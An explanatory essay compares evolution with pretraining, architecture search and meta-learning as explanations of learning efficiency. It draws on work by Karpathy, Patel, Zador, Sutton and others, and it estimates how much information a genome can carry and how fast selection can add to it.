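# Evolution as Pretraining, Architecture Search or Meta-Learning: What Each Comparison Says about Learning Efficiency

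## Three ways to compare evolution with machine learning

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. People learn many skills from far less data than artificial neural networks need, and evolution is a common explanation. An animal begins life after hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a network usually begins with random settings. Researchers disagree about what those years contributed. Selection may have supplied knowledge, which would make evolution resemble pretraining, which trains a network on a large body of general data before it learns a particular task. It may have supplied a good layout for the brain, as in architecture search, where a program trains networks with many different layouts and keeps those that perform best. Or it may have supplied a good way of learning, as in meta-learning, where a slow outer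 process adjusts how a system learns.

Deep learning systems need many orders of magnitude more data than humans, according to Wang's (2020) review, *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*. The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives figures for language. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition, limits language models to 100 million words of training data, roughly the amount a person learns from. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some three thousand times as much, and newer models often train on trillions. For pictures, the neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, cites a question-answering system that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To collect as many, a child would have to ask a question and get an answer every three seconds, day and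 night, for a year. These ratios overstate the gap in one respect, because they count all of a model's training, and a model that has read trillions of words knows about far more subjects than any child does.

Some animals seem to need hardly any experience to stand and walk. In *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, Henry, Richard-Yris and colleagues (2009) timed ten foals left undisturbed with their mothers. The foals first stood between 16 and 111 minutes after birth, 59 minutes on average, and first nursed at 104 minutes on average. According to *Does Juvenile Play Programme the Equine Musculoskeletal System?*, a foal moves with reasonable coordination within a few hours. Human children usually take their first unsupported steps at 10 to 14 months. An hour leaves little room for trial and error, so the foal must inherit much of what standing and walking require.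 The three comparisons differ over the form of this inheritance.

### One scheme for all three

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, much as the strength of a synapse does in a brain. The architecture is the fixed layout of units and the connections allowed between them. In a network where every unit connects to every other, Zador counts N² weights for N units, plus one threshold per unit, so a network of a thousand units has about a million adjustable numbers.

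A training signal, a reward or an error, tells the network what to improve, and a learning rule turns that signal into changes of the weights. Grimmer gives a typical rule, which in slightly altered notation reads

w(n+1) = w(n) + η(n) · P · ∇S(w(n))

Here S is the score that the training signal supplies, and ∇S is the change in the weights that would raise the score fastest. The learning rate η(n) sets the size of step n. P is a table of numbers that can make some connections more changeable, or plastic, than others.

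Animals also have a genome and a process of development, both of which come before any learning. The genome is the inherited DNA, and development is the growth of a single fertilised cell into a body, including a brain wired according to rules in that DNA. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares this growth to unpacking a compressed file, because development expands the compact genome into the brain's initial wiring. Four symbols are enough to describe animals and networks in one scheme.

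- g is the genome, the only one of the four that parents pass to their offspring.
- w0 stands for the starting weights, the strengths of connections before experience changes them.
- A is the architecture.
- L stands for the learning settings: the learning rule, the learning rates, the schedule on which those rates change with age, and the training signals.

Development turns g into w0, A and L. Experience during the animal's life then turns w0 into adult weights, within limits set by A and L. Animals that perform well leave more offspring, but they pass on g and not their adult weights, so selection acts on g. Researchers call learning within a lifetime the inner loop and selection across generations the outer loop.

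Training signals belong in L because evolution selected them too. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) makes this point about both the brain's learning rules and its loss functions (formulas that measure error). In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) also propose that the brain's training signals differ between regions and change over development. If this hypothesis is right, L could hold a lot of evolved detail.

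Grimmer's model of selection makes the scheme quantitative. Young birds meet a series of predators, and a bird that misidentifies one dies with probability ε. If f(n) is the chance of a mistake at the nth encounter, the chance of surviving childhood is the product of 1 − ε·f(n) over all encounters. With ε at 1%, a bird that makes 10 mistakes while growing up has about a 90% chance of surviving, and one that makes 50 has about a 61% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore acts on the whole learning curve, which a genome can improve by giving the chick a better start or by making it learn faster.

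Grimmer then splits the pressure on the genome into two sums, one for the effects that a change in g has through the starting weights w0 and one for its effects through the learning algorithm L. Grimmer holds the architecture A fixed for simplicity and notes that the results extend to architectures that evolve, which would add a sum for A. On this reading, evolution resembles pretraining if most of its contribution went through w0, architecture search if most went through A, and meta-learning if most went through L.

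The model assumes asexual reproduction and genes that vary smoothly, and its sums give the direction of selection at a given moment, which may differ from what selection has accumulated. A more concrete measure comes from a thought experiment in which we replace one component of an evolved animal with a generic substitute (random starting weights, a uniform layout, or a plain learning rule with constant rates) and measure how much more experience the animal needs. The component whose replacement adds the most contributed the most to learning efficiency. The three increases need not add up to a total, because a set of starting weights is useful only in the layout for which it evolved. Nobody can do this experiment on a real animal, but a simulation can come close. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), the simulated genome consists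 of an innate weight and a plasticity value for every connection, so g sets w0 and part of L.

### What each comparison claims

In the pretraining comparison, evolution stores knowledge in the strengths of the brain's connections. Zador describes the engineering counterpart, transfer learning, in which a network that has learned to tell elephants from giraffes can serve as the starting point for one that must tell trees from cars. Grimmer calculates that a line of parents and children stretching back 100,000 years, each hearing about 20,000 words a day, would have heard 730 billion words, on the scale of GPT-3's training data. That figure measures how much language selection could act on, not how much the genome kept, and the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* instead places pretraining in infancy (a foundation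 model is a large pretrained network that others adapt to many tasks), which would leave evolution to supply whatever infant learning starts from.

In the architecture comparison, the layout embodies assumptions about the world. The standard example is the convolutional network, which engineers modeled partly on the structure of the visual system. If a layer of 10,000 units is fully connected to an image of 10,000 pixels, it has 100 million weights. If each unit instead sees only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and all units share the same weights, the layer has 25. This wiring builds in the facts that nearby pixels belong together and that an object remains the same when it moves across the scene, so the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. Zador argues more generally that networks with more free parameters usually need more data, so a layout that removes the right parameters lets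 a network learn from less data.

The meta-learning comparison focuses on the process of learning. Wang describes an early experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, only one of which brought a reward, and got a new pair every six trials. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then repeat the choice if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys learned this policy only after many pairs, but then needed just one trial to find out which object in a new pair brought the reward. The outer loop, in which they learned the policy, ran within their own lives. In the evolutionary comparison it runs over generations, so that an animal is born already tuned to learn quickly.

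### Where the comparisons overlap

All three components act as a prior, or inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data. One component can often substitute for another. A connection whose weight starts at zero and can never change is equivalent to no connection, so a list of starting weights and plasticities can specify an architecture. The weights can also encode a learning process. Wang discusses recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, in which slow training of the weights produces fast learning that takes place in the activity alone.

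Of the three comparisons, pretraining and meta-learning overlap the most. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a popular algorithm, adjusts only the starting weights. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains that MAML's inner loop learns each of many tasks from the same starting weights, and its outer loop adjusts those weights to improve that learning. The paper compares the outer loop to evolution. MAML fits both labels because it produces starting weights, as pretraining does, and improves learning, as meta-learning does.

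The two methods can still choose very different starting points. In a toy case, a model with a single weight learns a quick skill, for which the best weight is 0, and a slow skill, for which the best weight is 10. Error on the quick skill is half the squared distance from 0, and one learning step closes 90% of the distance. Error on the slow skill is a twentieth of the squared distance from 10, and one step closes only 9%. Pretraining on both skills together picks the starting weight with the lowest combined error, 0.9. MAML picks the starting weight with the lowest combined error after one learning step on each skill, 8.9.

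| Starting weight | Combined error before learning | Combined error after one step on each skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (pretraining) | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 8.9 (MAML) | 39.9 | 0.45 |

The MAML start is almost nine times worse before any learning and nearly eight times better after one step. It stores what learning would be slow to find and leaves the rest to be learned. If the criterion counts mistakes at every stage, as it does for Grimmer's birds, the best start lies between the two. An animal that is clumsy at first may therefore still depend heavily on its inherited weights, so clumsiness alone doesn't show whether w0 or L matters more.

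### Five tests

The table shows what each comparison would predict if it alone held. Real animals will be mixtures of the three, and the mixture may differ from skill to skill.

| Test | Pretraining (w0 carries most) | Architecture search (A carries most) | Meta-learning (L carries most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a newborn do? | Useful things, before any relevant experience | Crude but organised responses; most skill waits for learning | Little at first, then rapid improvement |
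| How much must the genome store? | Most: detail about the strengths of many connections | Less: rules for which kinds of cell connect | Least: a few rules, rates, signals and dates that many connections share |
| Is fast learning confined to ancestral skills? | Yes, apart from close relatives of those skills | No, but a new skill must suit the layout | No, but new problems must fall within the variety that ancestors met |
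| What if early experience is missing or mistimed? | The basic skill appears anyway | The skill comes late, and later experience makes up for it | Lasting deficits if learning rates fall with age; otherwise only delay |
| What would make a machine more sample-efficient? | Better starting weights, from broader pretraining | Better layouts | Better learning rules, training signals and schedules |

The newborn test should check whether a skill appears before the experience that could have taught it, not just whether it is present soon after birth. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, brain maturity, not date of birth, predicts when a mammal first walks. The young of large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk can run early because pregnancy lasts longer, not because their brains mature faster. A foal and a one-year-old child are therefore closer in brain maturity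 than their ages suggest. Wang adds that an innate ability can appear on a fixed timetable well after birth. Newborns also have some experience already, since human foetuses move their legs from about the 14th week of pregnancy.

Different parts of one skill can also have different origins. *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model* followed 25 piglets over their first four days. The relative timing of the limbs did not change with age, while strides lengthened and walking speed rose slightly. Inheritance looks like the better explanation for the timing, but the longer strides could come from practice or growth.

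The three comparisons differ in how much the genome must store. A brain with a million neurons of 100 types has up to a trillion possible connections, each of which could have its own starting weight, but only 10,000 possible pairings of types. A learning rule that applies everywhere takes even less room. This ranking depends on how much the connections share, however. If L gives every connection its own plasticity, as in the simulated genome described above, it takes up as much room as w0. Conversely, starting weights take little room if a short rule can generate them.

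Fast learning outside ancestral skills depends mainly on how varied the ancestral environments were. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where its own groves are. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner beats all others across every possible problem, so even an evolved general learner is general only within some range. An outer loop with too few tasks narrows that range further. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) calls this meta-overfitting, where the learner adapts well to the outer loop's tasks but poorly to new ones. Quick learning of a recent human invention would therefore count against the pretraining comparison only if the invention did not reuse an old skill.

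Depriving animals of early experience is the most direct test of the schedule in L, since Grimmer notes that selection could use changing learning rates to control the timing of developmental stages. Henry and colleagues took nine other foals from their mothers at birth and handled them for about an hour. These foals stood later, at 102 minutes on average, but they had tried to get up while the handlers held them, so the delay is weak evidence about ability. At six months only two of the nine joined in social play, against nine of the ten undisturbed foals, and at one year they kept a greater distance from their peers. The two groups did not differ in the time they spent moving about. This suggests that social behaviour in horses depends more on well-timed experience than walking does. The experiment included only 19 animals, and because it always combined handling with separation, it cannot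 show which of the two caused the harm.

Testing the comparisons on machines turns each one into advice for building models, but competition rules can bias the result. Grimmer objects that BabyLM's cap on total data leaves no room for an outer loop, and proposes capping only the inner loop's data and testing models on languages they have not seen. Commercial practice can bias the result too. Mineault and colleagues observed in 2024 that major model updates still started from scratch, and that GPT-4 did not build on what GPT-3 had learned. Engineers do reuse layouts and training settings, so in the scheme's terms those lines of models inherited much of A and L, while w0 started as random numbers each time.

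## Who defends which comparison, and on what grounds

People who compare evolution with machine learning often combine a claim about brains with a recommendation about AI, but evidence for one may not support the other. An engineer can have good reasons to pretrain a network even if evolution did nothing similar, and a correct theory of the brain may not help anyone train a model.

### Inherited knowledge

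Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, defends the pretraining comparison in *Animals vs Ghosts* with the example of a newborn zebra. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error from rewards, begins by acting at random, and a zebra that began with random muscle movements could not run so soon. He infers that evolution has encoded in DNA a powerful starting point for the brain's billions of connections. In his view, much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, meaning growth on an inherited timetable, and the rest is largely fine-tuning, an adjustment of something that already works.

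His recommendation for AI addresses a problem that networks share with the zebra. A large network also has billions of adjustable numbers, and an occasional reward carries too little information to set them all from a random start. Researchers aren't going to rerun evolution, but the internet holds enough text to bring a network to a useful starting point, after which reinforcement learning can take over. He summarizes this as "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." The recommendation doesn't depend on his claim about zebras, because it requires only that a network needs a good starting point and that text can supply one.

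The claim about brains rests on inferring from the zebra's early running that its whole brain has a good starting point, but the running supports only part of that inference. Running is an ancient skill that all of the zebra's recent ancestors needed. A brain could inherit the circuits for it and still have to learn nearly everything else, including where to find water. The maturation explanation would be wrong if animals raised without practice or normal stimulation did not run at the usual age. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raises a different objection, that people also learn evolutionarily recent skills quickly.

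Karpathy himself partly conceded this point in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first said that evolution has some way of encoding the weights of our neural networks in DNA. Patel objected that three gigabytes of DNA cannot hold a value for every synapse, and that evolution seems closer to finding an algorithm that then does the learning within a lifetime. Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights, and spoke instead of dramatic compression and of learning algorithms that the genome encodes. Of these, only the inherited learning algorithms belong to L, because a compressed recipe for good starting weights is still part of w0.

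Karpathy also distinguished two effects of pretraining. A network picks up facts from the text, and it develops internal circuits for solving problems and adapting to new material in its input. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to strip many of them out and keep a "cognitive core". If the ability to learn is the valuable product of pretraining, pretraining is itself a kind of meta-learning, as Patel suggested in the same conversation.

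Karpathy also claims that people use reinforcement learning for motor skills and hardly at all for intellectual tasks, but he and Patel did not discuss how to test this. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, rejects the claim because he predicts himself and other people better when he assumes the opposite. Zvi's objection is a personal impression, as is Karpathy's claim so far.

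### The storage objection and the argument for structure

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel returns to the subject and points out that the largest models take up terabytes, while the human genome takes up three gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins. Patel argues that evolution must therefore have found good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which engineers fix before training) and good loss functions, while the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within each lifetime.

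His figure favors the other side, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. The comparison still rules out only a full copy of the weights, not a short rule that generates them. The protein-coding share is also a poor guide, because much of the DNA that controls how a brain grows lies outside it. The genome's storage capacity limits how much independent detail evolution could pass on, but it does not show whether that detail went into w0, A or L.

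Patel's stronger argument would hold even if pretraining did make up for evolution. A model that had caught up should need no more data than an educated person to learn each further skill. But a person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while AI developers collect work from at least hundreds of experts for each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student practises once or twice. Developers train to a commercial standard and may buy more data than they need, so these numbers may overstate the requirement. Patel's argument would be refuted if a pretrained model mastered an unfamiliar profession with only as much practice as a trainee gets.

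In his 2019 critique of pure learning, Zador argues that animal behaviour must come largely from the genome, because animals do most things well too early in life to have learned them. He says they are born with highly structured brain wiring, which also lets them learn quickly. Because the genome is small, it can hold only compact rules for growing that wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that artificial networks might learn faster if their wiring had to pass through a similar bottleneck.

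The genomic bottleneck constrains mammals, but not every animal. According to *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), a preprint from Zador's laboratory, the worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, which can hold 200 million bits. Its 302 neurons allow about 90,000 connections, so the genome could list every one with room to spare, even at several bits per connection. If worms nonetheless grow their wiring from compact rules, lack of space is not the reason.

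Zador's conclusion also covers two of the three components, since compact rules could set both A and w0. The case for A in particular would weaken if networks with a brain-like layout and random weights learned no faster than networks with a generic layout. The recommendation for AI also depends on the premise that compressing a network's wiring into a small code makes the network generalise better, for example because compact rules keep what is common to many situations and drop the rest. Without that benefit, engineers would have no reason to compress the wiring, because they can already store and copy billions of weights exactly.

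Evolution could also have improved learning just by making brains bigger. Larger models do need less data, and Patel uses a published scaling law to ask how much less. In the 2022 Chinchilla work, which studied how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data, the error of a language model with M parameters and D tokens of training data has the form

error = e₀ + a/M^α + b/D^β

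For a fixed budget of computation, proportional to M times D, the error is lowest when α·a/M^α equals β·b/D^β. If M then grows without limit, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error returns to its old level. The model therefore needs (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data to reach the same error. With the original estimates of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is about 8.5, and Patel gives it as roughly ten. He puts the human advantage in data efficiency at a factor of thousands to millions, so size alone cannot explain it if brains obey the same law. That is doubtful, because the law describes one family of models learning from text. Patel concludes that people are on a different curve.

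### Evolution as the process that makes learners

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, thinks human learning and AI training look so different because people have matched the wrong processes. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, should be compared with evolution. Human learning should be compared with in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Both evolution and pretraining are slow, compress a huge amount of experience, and can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. A person and a model given examples can both pick up a skill quickly.

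Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. This does little to decide between the three comparisons, because in Grimmer's model the same kind of gradient acts on both w0 and L, so selection can improve knowledge as easily as it can improve learning.

The comparison therefore depends mostly on how well in-context learning matches learning over a human lifetime. A calculation by Patel seems to support this match. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. When the same model reads a token in its input, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. On this measure, pretraining compresses as drastically as evolution must, while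 the model keeps recent input in detail. But storage space is weak evidence of learning. A token from a vocabulary of roughly a hundred thousand carries about 17 bits, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be a reworking of what the model already has.

The mapping also does not account for some differences between models and people. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a model starts each session from the same place, while people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain, perhaps during sleep. Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA could hold and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. Pretraining apparently does the work of evolution and much of the work of childhood and schooling. Buckman's mapping would fail if models could not learn from their input, however long, what a new employee learns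 in a few months.

In his 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a research programme for building AI with an outer loop. He takes evolution as proof that a fairly simple search can produce general intelligence, and notes that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning. He therefore argues that researchers should automate the invention of architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which learners train. Generating environments goes beyond the three comparisons, because the scheme of g, w0, A and L treats the environment as given.

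Clune doesn't need to take a position on what evolution stored, because his argument requires only that evolution produced us. But we can't infer from this how much computation a similar search would need. Evolution used an enormous number of lives, and a search program has to compete with engineers who already know a great deal about learning. His recommendation would look poor if wide-ranging automated searches with the same amount of computation kept losing to human designs.

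### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that evolution is an outer loop but denies that AI developers need one like it. He compares the genome to the code that trains a model. Training code specifies an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal, but the trained model exists only after someone runs the code on data. Similarly, a brain acquires its knowledge during life, and the engineers who write the training code do the work that evolution did for animals.

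Engineers sometimes use automated searches to design AI systems. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes considers it plausible that such searches will help choose the number of layers or the learning rate, because these settings involve trade-offs that are easiest to settle by trial. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He does not think this supports the evolution analogy, because the search adjusts only a handful of numbers inside an algorithm that people designed. For him, the analogy depends on whether the outer loop, here the automated search, does most of the design.

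Co-Reyes and colleagues built a program to search for new reinforcement-learning rules, and one run settled on temporal-difference learning, a standard method that trains a system on changes in its own predictions of reward. But they had deliberately designed the search language to express existing algorithms, so this method was already available to the program. An outer loop that invented a powerful learning algorithm its designers had not foreseen would count against Byrnes's forecast for AI. His account of the brain rests mainly on his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evidence that the cortex holds detailed knowledge before any experience would count against that claim.

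Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the idea that AI will make a sudden leap in ability because early humans did. Pope argues that learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimisation than evolution applied to the genome, but that most of what each individual learned was lost at death. Humans pulled ahead when they began to pass on substantial knowledge. AI developers never had this problem, because they can keep a trained network and build on it. If Pope is right, pretraining on human text is better described as a substitute for culture than for evolution.

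Marblestone, one of the neuroscientists behind the 2016 proposal about the brain's varied training signals, thinks that evolution put much of its complexity into those signals and their timing. In a conversation that Patel cites, he argued that loss functions were evolution's more significant discovery. A language model in pretraining, by contrast, has one simple goal, to predict the next token. Training signals also suit a small genome, because a simple signal can guide a lot of learning. For instance, a crude inherited face detector could reward an infant for looking at people, which would give the infant the experience it needs to learn to tell them apart.

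An added signal can make a large difference to some game-playing systems. DeepMind's Agent57 received internal rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, including games where points are so rare that other systems learned almost nothing. This supports the idea that the right signals make a skill learnable, but it is weak evidence that they account for human efficiency, because Agent57 needed far more play than any person gets. Byrnes, who also thinks the brain has inherited reward signals, expects most of the efficiency gap to come from a better, undiscovered learning algorithm. Marblestone's proposal would be hard to defend if a network with a single general goal, such as predicting its next input, learned as much as a child does from a child's experience.

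### Learning from interaction

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the pretraining recommendation itself. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and knowledge as something one can check against experience. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas a language model learns what a person would say and in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. Sutton concludes that text cannot give a model a prior in the proper sense, because a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and this setup doesn't define any truth.

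In support, he says psychologists find prediction and trial and error among the basic processes of animal learning, but no process in which an animal is shown the correct action. He treats school as a late exception found only in humans. He concludes that researchers should build agents that learn continually from a stream of sensation, action and reward. He adds that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance.

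Patel replied that children imitate, and that Arctic seal hunters have to copy their elders because they could not work out the many steps alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small layer on top of the basic processes. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel makes the stronger case on the recommendation. Models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad learned from checkable answers, which meets Sutton's demand for a ground truth, but reinforcement learning could not have got them there if they had not first been trained on human text. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning about the physical world. The board game Go supports him better, because AlphaZero, which used no human games, was stronger than AlphaGo, which started from them. Karpathy doubts that this carries over, since Go is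 a simple, closed environment.

The squirrel example does not clearly favour either side, because squirrels learn without labelled examples, as Sutton says, but begin with an inherited brain, as Karpathy says. Sutton said little about evolution in the interview, but his framework allows for it. He accepts prior knowledge wherever there is a reward to check it against, and he describes an animal's reward as avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, which is presumably inherited. So his disagreement with Karpathy about animals is largely over how much an animal has before it starts to learn. According to Patel, evolution first made agents that pursue rewards and can imitate when it suits them, while AI developers first make an imitator and then train it with rewards.

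If newborn animals acted skilfully without trial and error, that would count against Sutton's picture of animal learning. His recommendation for AI has a separate test: whether agents that start without human data can match pretrained ones outside closed games. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

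## How much information a genome can carry, and how fast selection can add to it

The three comparisons differ on where evolution's contribution went, but all of it had to fit into DNA, and natural selection had to put it there. The storage limit is easy to calculate, but biologists still disagree about how fast selection can add information, and their estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

### What fits into the genome

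Each position in the genome holds one of four possible base pairs, which takes two bits to record, so the human genome's 3.2 billion positions come to 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes counts a whole byte (eight bits) for each position, as a text file would. Everyone carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

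Much of the genome may do nothing for the body. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) puts the share under purifying selection, which weeds out harmful mutations, at 7% or more. At 7%, that is 49 of the 700 megabytes the paper gives for the whole genome, enough for the text of about 80 books. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites a figure of less than 15% for the share under detectable selection, which would be at most 120 megabytes. The ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported in 2012 that about 80% of the genome takes part in some biochemical activity. Critics replied that a protein can bind to DNA without benefiting the organism.

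Even if researchers agreed on what share of the genome is under selection, counting two bits per selected position would be a poor measure of the information selection has stored. Hledík and colleagues point out that a selected region often holds less, because several sequences would work equally well there. Regions with no detectable selection can still hold some information, because selection may act very weakly on thousands of positions.

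Peck and Waxman use a standard model of evolution, the NK model, to show that counting the bases under purifying selection can greatly overstate how much information selection has added to a genome. A population starts with one random genome and adopts one helpful mutation after another until no single change helps. In the extreme version of the model, where the effect of every base depends on every other base, a genome of 5 million bases reaches this point after about 17 mutations. Any further single change does harm, so all 5 million positions are under purifying selection, and counting 2 bits for each gives 10 million bits. Yet selection has altered only about one base in 300,000, and the rest are still random. Bases in real genomes depend on each other less than this, but the 49 megabytes still can't serve as a firm minimum. The maximum of 0.8 gigabytes is firm because it depends only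 on the genome's length.

### What the brain's wiring would need

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024). The paper gives no source for these round numbers, but the argument would hold even if either were far off. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. Listing the target of every synapse therefore takes 3.6 quadrillion bits, roughly 450 terabytes, not counting synapse strengths.

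| Item | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.8 gigabytes | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights at two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 175 |
| Kimi K2, an open model of 2025, a trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 1,250 |
| List of synapse targets in a human brain | 450 terabytes | about 570,000 |

Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which would shorten a list of every synapse's target, but the list would still be far too long for the genome. If each neuron could choose among only 10,000 neighbours, each target would take about 13 bits and the list would fill more than 160 terabytes, as much as about 200,000 genomes can hold. The genome has only about one bit for every 15,000 synapses.

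### A short rule in place of a long list

A short rule can sometimes specify a network that would otherwise need a long list of weights. For example, if each of 1,000 light sensors in a row can connect to any of 1,000 units in the next layer, listing the million weights at one byte each takes a megabyte. But suppose every unit has a weight of 2 from the sensor directly in front of it, −1 from each of that sensor's two neighbours, and 0 from all the others. That rule specifies every weight, and it would be the same length for a billion sensors.

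The rule also produces a network that can mark the edges of objects before any training. Under even light of brightness 1, a unit computes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and does not respond. Where the brightness jumps from 1 to 3, the unit on the dim side computes 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and the unit on the bright side computes 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. If the million weights had to store randomly assigned phone numbers, no rule could shorten the list, because nothing about one number helps to predict the next.

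Information is compressible if a short rule can regenerate it, but n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. A genome of 6.4 billion bits can specify at most 2 to the power of 6.4 billion wirings, while a full list of connection targets can describe 2 to the power of 3.6 million billion. Nearly all possible wirings are therefore impossible for a human genome to encode, however development works. Inherited starting weights can be good only where short rules produce good ones. Researchers test whether they do with algorithms that compress networks into small artificial genomes.

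For the pretraining comparison, the limit on what a genome can carry matters more for facts than for circuits, the two products of pretraining that Karpathy distinguished. Evolution can have passed on very few arbitrary facts, because they compress badly. Circuits built from a repeated pattern, such as the edge detector, compress well, so evolution could have set their weights in some detail.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe how development might unpack such rules. Some stretches of DNA specify proteins, and others are sites where proteins bind. The strength of this binding determines which genes are active in each cell, which determines the cell's type and how it interacts with its neighbours. They compare the genome to the middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few units and then reconstruct it. The embryo does the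 reconstruction, but unlike the artificial network, it has to build its own decoder as it grows.

Physics and chemistry also shape an organism in ways the genome doesn't have to specify, much as they shape a cake while it bakes. This is one reason genetically identical animals differ in detail even when they grow up in nearly identical conditions. Such differences are hard to reconcile with an exact inherited plan.

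### How many bits selection can add in a generation

Robert Worden published an upper limit on the speed of evolution in 1995 and defended it against later work in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He measures the information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. By this measure, a species with only blue eyes has one bit more for eye colour than a species split evenly between blue and brown. If each pair has N offspring, the species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Intuitively, two of the N must survive to keep the population steady, and choosing one in N/2 conveys that many bits. Four offspring per pair allow 1 bit and sixteen allow 3, shared among all the traits of the species.

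Actual gains could be much smaller. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and makes its owners 20% fitter. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2% to fitness. About one individual in 16 already has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage that variant takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a gain of about 0.03 bits per generation. This estimate leaves out the wait for useful mutations to arise.

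*Why have sex?* (MacKay, 2002) reaches a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. In its model, a genome is a row of G switches, and fitness is the number in the right position. Each couple has four children, and the fitter half of all the children survive to breed. Without sex, children differ from their parents only by mutation, and once most switches are right, most mutations do harm. The species gains about 1 bit per generation. With sex, a child takes each switch at random from one parent or the other. The children's average fitness stays the same as their parents', but individual fitness varies by an amount proportional to √G. Keeping the fitter half therefore raises the average by an amount also proportional to √G. For a genome of 1,000 switches, MacKay's equations give about 80 generations to get every switch right with sex, and between 1,000 and 2,000 without.

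Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a simple sum absurd. He argues that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work, so fitness is closer to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. But MacKay's survivors are the top half by rank, and ranking by a product gives the same order as ranking by the sum of its factors' logarithms unless some factor is zero, which weakens this objection. Worden's case is stronger for protein folding, where the effect of one change depends on many others. A new organ whose parts are useless separately would also fit his account better than MacKay's. MacKay's assumption may still suit traits that depend on many genes of small effect, and Hledík and colleagues note that studies of human genetic variation often find this pattern.

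Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit. They define information as the degree to which selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would give. Their limit on the gain per generation is

gain ≤ k · N · C, where C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

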